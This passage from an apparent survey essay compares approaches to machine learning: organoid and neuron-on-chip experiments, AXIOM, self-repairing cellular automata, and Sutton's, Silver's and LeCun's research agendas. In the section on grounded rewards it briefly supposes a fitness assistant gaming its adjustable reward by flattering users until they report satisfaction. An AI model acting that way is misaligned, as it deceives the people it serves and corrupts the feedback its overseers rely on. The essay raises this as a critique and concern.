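In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found stronger learning with a different kind of feedback. They used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Pulses to two neurons represented the angle of the pole, and the firing of two others pushed the cart. The team chose these neurons after testing which ones influenced which.

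Whenever the average time over the last five attempts fell below the average over the last 20, the system delivered rapid pulses to other neurons in the organoid. In the adaptive condition, reinforcement learning software chose which pair to stimulate, favoring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement. In another condition, the choice was random. The pulses came only between attempts, so they couldn't steer the cart directly.

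A 15-minute cycle counted as proficient if it matched the top 1% of results from a random controller. In the 2024 preprint, 22.8% of cycles were proficient with adaptive stimulation, 4.4% with random stimulation and 2.3% with none. The published version, UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (*Cell Reports*, 2026), gives 46% for adaptive and 4.5% for random stimulation. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level.

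The random condition is a good control because it stimulated the same kind of tissue after the same kind of failure. The large gap between the two conditions shows that the choice of neurons matters. Random pulses helped only slightly, which gives little support to the idea that avoiding unpredictability is enough to teach a network. The organoids had no dopamine, so the cortical tissue itself must be able to change. But the tissue did not find the solution alone, since the software used a reward signal to select which changes to encourage.

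Robbins and colleagues also cite a study in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells, appeared to learn Pong when connected to the game in a similar way. This is a reason to be cautious about small improvements, because a material whose electrical properties depend on past stimulation can seem to learn without anything like a brain.

### Who was playing Doom?

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. A PPO program used information about the game to set how the cells were stimulated through eight channels. Other software turned the cells' firing into moves, turns and shots. Both the cells and the software could change during training, so it was unclear which of them was learning to play.

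According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, which would suggest that the cells contributed. The developers also reported that rewards kept rising after they stopped the stimulating software from learning. But Cognitive Wonderland found no published figures for this and suspects that the algorithm might have played better by controlling the game directly.

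The code includes options that replace the neurons' signal with noise or silence. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested these options using a program in place of living neurons. On the main computer, 27% of episodes passed a chosen reward threshold with the program's signal intact, compared with 7% with noise and 8% with silence. The software that reads the signal therefore plays worse without it. But because the test didn't use living neurons, it can't show whether they learn anything. A more informative test would run the same software with living neurons and then with a fixed artificial circuit in their place.

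### AXIOM

Active inference can also be tested without living cells. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a program of that name from the company VERSES AI that learns simple games without a neural network, backpropagation or a store of past experience. It has four parts:

1. One part sorts pixels into objects by color and location. Each object has a position, a color and a size.
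2. Another groups objects of similar color and shape into types, such as "ball".
3. A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share.
4. The last part learns when each motion occurs and when rewards follow, depending on the player's action, the type of object, and which other object is nearby.

Each part of AXIOM is a mixture model, which explains data as coming from one of several clusters. AXIOM adds a cluster when none of the existing ones explains a new observation well enough. Suppose an empty new cluster would give the observation a probability density of 0.01, and the setting that controls how readily AXIOM adds clusters is 0.1. The threshold is their product, 0.001. If the best existing cluster gives the observation a density of 0.02, AXIOM assigns it there. If that density is only 0.0001, AXIOM creates a new cluster.

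Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging clusters and keeps the merges that improve its predictions of motion and reward, as measured by free energy. For example, it may have stored several cases in which a ball hit the bottom of the screen in different places and the player lost a point. Merging them produces the general rule that the player loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom edge. AXIOM chooses actions by simulating possible sequences and scoring them on expected reward and how much it would learn.

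Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3 on ten games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. The table shows total reward per run, averaged over ten runs, so it reflects early learning as well as final performance. The last column shows results for a version of AXIOM whose planner ignores how much AXIOM would learn.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the learning bonus |
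|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average score of the three programs in six games, tied for the highest in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat both rivals in every game, but it did not in those last two. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt, but in Impact it was smaller than the variation between runs.

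As the last column shows, AXIOM scored higher without the learning bonus in eight of the ten games, although most of the differences were modest. This raises doubt about how much active inference contributed, because the bonus is what most distinguishes AXIOM's planning from ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Removing cluster merging had a much larger effect in some games. It lowered the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, but raised it in Cross.

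AXIOM is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It takes 18 milliseconds per step to update its model, while BBF takes 135. But AXIOM also spends 252 to 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which BBF does not do, so it needs more time per step overall.

When every object changed shape halfway through Explode, AXIOM kept playing without difficulty. After a color change, it created new object types, lost some reward and then recovered. This test was milder than the altered Atari games, in which researchers froze the agents' weights, because AXIOM could keep learning.

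AXIOM's main limitation is that its designers built in assumptions about objects, motion and contact that fit the games. VERSES AI made the ten games for this test, using single-colored shapes that rarely interact. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers supplied the assumptions, and leave Atari and Minecraft to future work. The theory-building program EMPA showed a similar advantage when it started with the right concepts. AXIOM learns from reward, so its success is evidence against training large networks from scratch, not against reinforcement learning as a problem.

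### Networks that repair themselves

Neural cellular automata test sturdiness more directly. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues published *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, in which a picture grows from a single cell on a grid. Each cell holds 16 numbers, four of which give its color and transparency. Every cell updates its numbers with the same small network of about 8,000 weights, using information only from itself and its eight neighbors.

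The team then erased parts of the finished pictures. A model trained to grow a lizard and keep its shape could regrow much of what was missing, although its training had not included damage. Other models did worse, and some patterns grew out of control. When the team added damage to the training, the models repaired themselves much more reliably. In 2025, Pietro Miotti and colleagues at Google built similar cells from logic gates and trained them to draw a checkerboard. When they switched off a block of cells, the remaining cells still completed the pattern around it.

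These systems have no central controller while they run, but their training used a global signal. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared the whole picture with a target and used backpropagation to adjust the shared rule. Self-organisation therefore explains the repair, but not how the cells got a rule that makes repair possible, which in animals came from evolution.

Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi (2020) applied the same idea to learning in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*. Each connection in a simulated robot's network had its own version of Hebb's rule:

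Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the five numbers η, A, B, C and D for each connection and kept the changes that earned more reward. The weights started at random in every episode. Using only these local rules, a four-legged robot learned to walk in fewer than 100 time steps, without any reward signal during the episode.

The researchers evolved the robots with an intact body and with a damaged right front leg, then tested them with a damaged left front leg. Robots with local learning rules adjusted better to the new damage, traveling about 450 units on average, compared with about 70 for robots with fixed weights. On the intact body, however, the robots with fixed weights traveled farther, about 1,600 units compared with 1,050. Reward still determined which rules survived, but no network used it to adjust its weights while walking.

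## What researchers on each side propose to build

Richard Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning, calls large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). Other critics use the same phrase for deep reinforcement learning. Yann LeCun is just as critical of language models, but he wants machines to learn mainly by prediction and very little from reward. The argument about what to build next is therefore mostly about how much a learner should know at the start and how much it can learn by watching, rather than about neuroscience versus reinforcement learning.

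### Sutton's continuing learner

In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn from records of what people wrote, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the network. He also said that the models have no goal, because predicting the next word has no effect on the world, and that without a goal no reply is better than another.

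Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice a mistake and change its approach, and that models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model has the goal of finding the proof, but he compared mathematics to planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works by acting in it. His criticism applies better to pretraining than to current models. Rewarding code that passes its tests gives a model a standard of correctness, and GPT-6 Astra tested its own predictions in unfamiliar games. But Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, and Sutton wants the weights to keep updating.

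Sutton's agent has a policy, a value function, a perception component that builds a description of the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what actions lead to. All four learn from one stream of sensation, action and reward that lasts the agent's whole life. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information for this, Sutton replied that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses.

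OaK, short for "options and knowledge", adds a way for the agent to invent its own concepts. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. The abstract of Sutton's talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, lists five steps. Sutton illustrates the idea with a video of a baby exploring toys, and a rattle makes a convenient example:

1. The agent constructs a new feature out of ones it already has, such as "the toy is making a noise".
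2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, such as grasping the toy and shaking it until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward will come on the way.
5. It plans with this model, treating the whole option as a single move.

The results of planning indicate which features are useful, and the agent builds further features from those.

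Suppose the option "walk to the door" takes five steps, each with a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The option's model predicts a total discounted reward of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) = −4.1. If being at the door has a value of 10, discounting over five steps reduces it to 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9, so the option's value is 5.9 − 4.1 = 1.8. The agent gets this from one calculation instead of simulating every step, which saves more computation as the distance grows. An agent choosing among four actions has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², possible plans of 20 steps, while one choosing among five options has only 5⁴ = 625 possible plans of four options.

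Every weight in OaK also has its own learning rate, which the agent tunes by checking changes to the weight against later experience. A weight that encodes something lasting, such as how objects fall, could then become stable, while one that encodes where the keys are keeps changing quickly.

Parts of this architecture exist in published work. In 2023 Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues tested self-set subtasks in small grid worlds. Options that took account of the main reward were more useful for planning than options that took the shortest path to a doorway. Nobody has demonstrated the whole architecture at large scale. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said the main reason was that nobody has reliable continual learning yet.

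### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

Sutton thinks learning has to continue because the world is far larger than any agent. It contains other minds as complicated as the agent's own, so no training set can cover everything the agent will meet. He told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their own clients and company.

An agent too small to represent its whole environment benefits from continuing to learn, even if the environment never changes. It can't handle every situation well with one fixed set of weights, but it can keep adjusting them to the situation it is in. In 2007 Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver demonstrated this in computer Go, where the rules never change. A learner that kept adjusting its weights to the current position did better than one that settled on a fixed set.

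Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to pursue these ideas. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the target as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. On current chips, reading a trillion one-byte weights from memory takes very roughly 30 joules, which is all the energy a 20-watt system uses in a second and a half. So the agent would have to leave most of its weights idle at any moment, or run on new hardware.

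According to the same page, Sutton claims that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He was less optimistic in his MIT lecture, and continual backpropagation was designed to prevent loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

The best evidence for OaK would be an agent that started without knowledge of its environment, ran for a very long time without engineers resetting it, and learned each new skill faster because of the options it had invented earlier. Comparing it with an agent that lacked the five steps would show whether they caused the faster learning. Sutton's case would be weaker if agents stopped improving even after researchers had solved continual learning, or if pretrained models with good memory could learn on the job for years without changing their weights. Until continual learning works, however, Sutton can attribute any failure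 of OaK's other parts to its absence.

### The dispute over imitation

Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them, much as language models do. Sutton replied that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only prediction and learning by trial and error. He dismissed school as a special case, since squirrels learn about the world without it. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

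His strongest point is that a training example may not contain the actions a learner needs. A baby hears its mother say a word but doesn't receive the commands for its own tongue and lips, so it has to find them by trying. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, report that babies' first vocal experiments don't resemble the language around them and occur even in children with hearing loss. Babies don't start walking by copying adults either. They roll and crawl first, and then practise a great deal. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour in toddlers at play.

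Children do learn by watching others. In 2002 György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, and the others used their hands. The infants apparently copied the odd method only when the adult seemed to have chosen it. Patel's example came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this account of culture but called it a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

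Other animals imitate too. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorting sounds over some of the notes as adult finches sang. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted note, and more when a note the researchers often distorted was left undistorted. The finch learns its target song by listening and seems to learn to sing it through something like reinforcement learning.

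Sutton is right that animals don't receive labelled examples of their own muscle commands, but watching and listening can give them a goal to practise toward, which greatly narrows the search for the right commands. He and Patel mainly disagree about how much of human intelligence depends on learning from others in this way. A squirrel is a poor test case because people developed skills such as hunting seals and making semiconductors by learning from one another.

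### Silver's era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress. Programs such as AlphaZero discovered their own strategies, but only in simulators with exact rules and a clear reward. Language models gained breadth by learning from people, but lost much of this ability to discover. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could correct it. They forecast that agents' own experience will eventually dwarf the human data used to train today's systems.

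Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test each attempt. They want agents to learn in the same way from months or years of continuous activity, using computers, sensors and laboratory equipment. The agents would plan with world models, and perhaps reason in something other than human language.

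They also want "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action caused instead of what an expert thinks of it beforehand. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake, not from a judge who has only read the recipe. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination.

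The adjustable reward is a concession to people who want to steer their machines, since *Reward is enough*, which Silver and Sutton co-wrote, had defended a single fixed reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to their later paper, agrees that future agents will learn from long streams of interaction, but points out that misleading feedback can move an adjustable reward further from what people want. A fitness assistant might raise its reward by praising users until they report satisfaction. Silver and Sutton admit that they cannot guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

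The other difficulty is slow feedback. A proof checker can judge millions of attempts, but advice about fitness may take a month to show any effect, so each user would provide 120 results in ten years. A million users would give the agent 12 million results a year, though each would be very noisy. Silver and Sutton themselves expect the slow pace of physical experience to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

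### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). Junhyuk Oh, who leads the company's reinforcement learning work, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so it may try to automate part of its own research.

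Ineffable Intelligence's plans are known mainly from its investors. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will acquire all its knowledge, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through experience, without pretraining or imitation. This goes well beyond the published evidence. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and AlphaZero learned without human games but had a perfect simulator of its environment.

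The plan also seems to conflict with Sutton's. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation. Oak Lab's founders say the real world is far more complex than any simulator, and call synthetic data a big mistake. Sutton's position has also changed since 2025, when he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation for the era of experience. A year later he was calling for a thorough reworking of deep learning.

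Ineffable's approach would gain strong support if an agent trained without human data developed abilities its designers hadn't built training tasks for, and could use them outside the simulator. If every new ability required a new training world, the designers would still be supplying the knowledge, through the worlds they build. It would also count against the approach if agents that started from pretrained models consistently learned more from the same experience.

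### LeCun's predictive world models

LeCun, who once called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake, proposed an architecture in 2022 centred on a world model that learns from video and other sensory data. A separate module computes a cost, such as the distance from a goal, and the agent searches for actions that the world model predicts will lead to a low cost. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the estimate of future cost when a plan turns out differently from the prediction.

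He also has a view about what the model should predict. If a glass falls off a table, a program that predicts video must guess where every splinter will land. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only an abstract code for what comes next, which can keep "the glass is broken" and leave out the splinters:

1. An encoder network turns the present scene into a code, a list of numbers.
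2. Another encoder does the same for a later or hidden part of the scene.
3. A predictor estimates the second code from the first, and training reduces the difference.

Without a safeguard, the encoders could give every scene the same code, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers prevent this by, for example, making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or by penalising codes that vary too little.

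The agent plans by choosing the action whose predicted code is closest to the goal's code. Suppose the goal's code is (1, 0), and the model predicts that pushing a cup will lead to (0.2, 0.6) and lifting it will lead to (0.9, 0.1). The distances to the goal are 1.0 for pushing and 0.14 for lifting, so the agent lifts the cup.

In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun then worked, published a test of this method. They trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then a predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Without any reward or further practice, the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressively little robot data, although the tasks were much simpler than tidying a kitchen. EfficientZero's gains from self-prediction on Atari also support predicting codes.

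LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The company aims to build systems that predict how actions lead to consequences and plan under real-world constraints, "with an emphasis on safety and reliability", according to a statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training target but found current models brittle.

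The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks "world model" has become a label for everything that present AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). The same article describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on taxi directions in New York. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map. This is weak evidence about current language models, however, because that model had learned only from directions.

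LeCun's plan has more in common with Sutton's than their slogans suggest. Both use a learned transition model and planning, and LeCun's estimate of future cost is a value function with the sign reversed. They disagree about whether an agent can learn most of what it needs by watching, before it acts. Experiments with robots could test this for a given task. If a robot trained on video needed far less practice in an unfamiliar home than one pretrained on text and demonstrations, that would be good evidence for LeCun's approach. If systems that predict pixels or words did equally well with the same robot data, he would lose his main reason for predicting abstract representations instead.

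### Joining observation to action

LeCun also co-wrote *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* with two other researchers, including its lead author, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux. They observe that AI models learn essentially nothing once in use, because engineers decide what data to collect, which training method comes next and when to stop. A toddler makes those decisions alone, and may explore a new toy by handling it, watching a playmate, listening to an explanation or imagining what it could do.

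The paper calls learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. Babies use System A when they learn the sounds of their native language. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at telling those sounds apart and worse at hearing distinctions found only in other languages. They use System B when they learn to walk. Each system has weaknesses that the other can reduce. System A can't easily tell causes from correlations and has no way to decide what data to seek next. System B can test causes, but it needs many attempts and a well-specified reward.

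System B needs help because there are so many possible actions. A body with 200 independent movements, each with only three settings, has 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible postures. Observation can reveal which combinations matter and group them into skills. Dupoux and colleagues note that babies also start with blurred vision and muscles that work in groups, which keeps the problem small at first.

System M, the proposed controller, would decide when to observe, when to act and what data to learn from. An outer process resembling evolution, rather than engineers working by hand, would adjust the controller and the starting state of Systems A and B, keeping the versions that learn well during a simulated lifetime. Gupta's experiment with evolving bodies had the same two-level structure and needed a great deal of simulated experience even for simple creatures, so the amount of computing required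 is a serious objection. The paper describes the proposal as a high-level roadmap, and there is more evidence for its separate parts than for the combination.

Sutton's agent has no comparable switch, because it predicts and acts at every moment. To justify System M, researchers would need to show that an agent with a learned controller beats the same agent running the best fixed schedule engineers can write, when both get equal data in an unfamiliar environment. If the fixed schedule consistently did better, or if an agent like Sutton's did as well without a controller, System M would be unnecessary.

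Researchers in the NeuroAI movement want to base the design of AI more closely on brains. Besides their embodied Turing test, Zador and colleagues called in 2022 for researchers trained in both engineering and neuroscience, a shared platform for testing artificial animals, and more basic research on how neural circuits compute. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* presents the opposing view that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In vision, for example, networks that learned their own image processing overtook programs with hand-designed edge detectors.

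This is a better reply to engineers who copy particular circuits than to Zador's point about evolution. Animals don't start from nothing, as *Reward is enough* itself conceded. Sutton's alternative is to copy what one agent has learned. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but a digital agent could do so once and pass its weights to all later agents, which would then start with knowledge that nobody had designed.

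The NeuroAI case would be much stronger if neuroscientists discovered a mechanism that then made machines learn faster from the same data. Engineers developed distributional reinforcement learning before neuroscientists found evidence of it in the brain.
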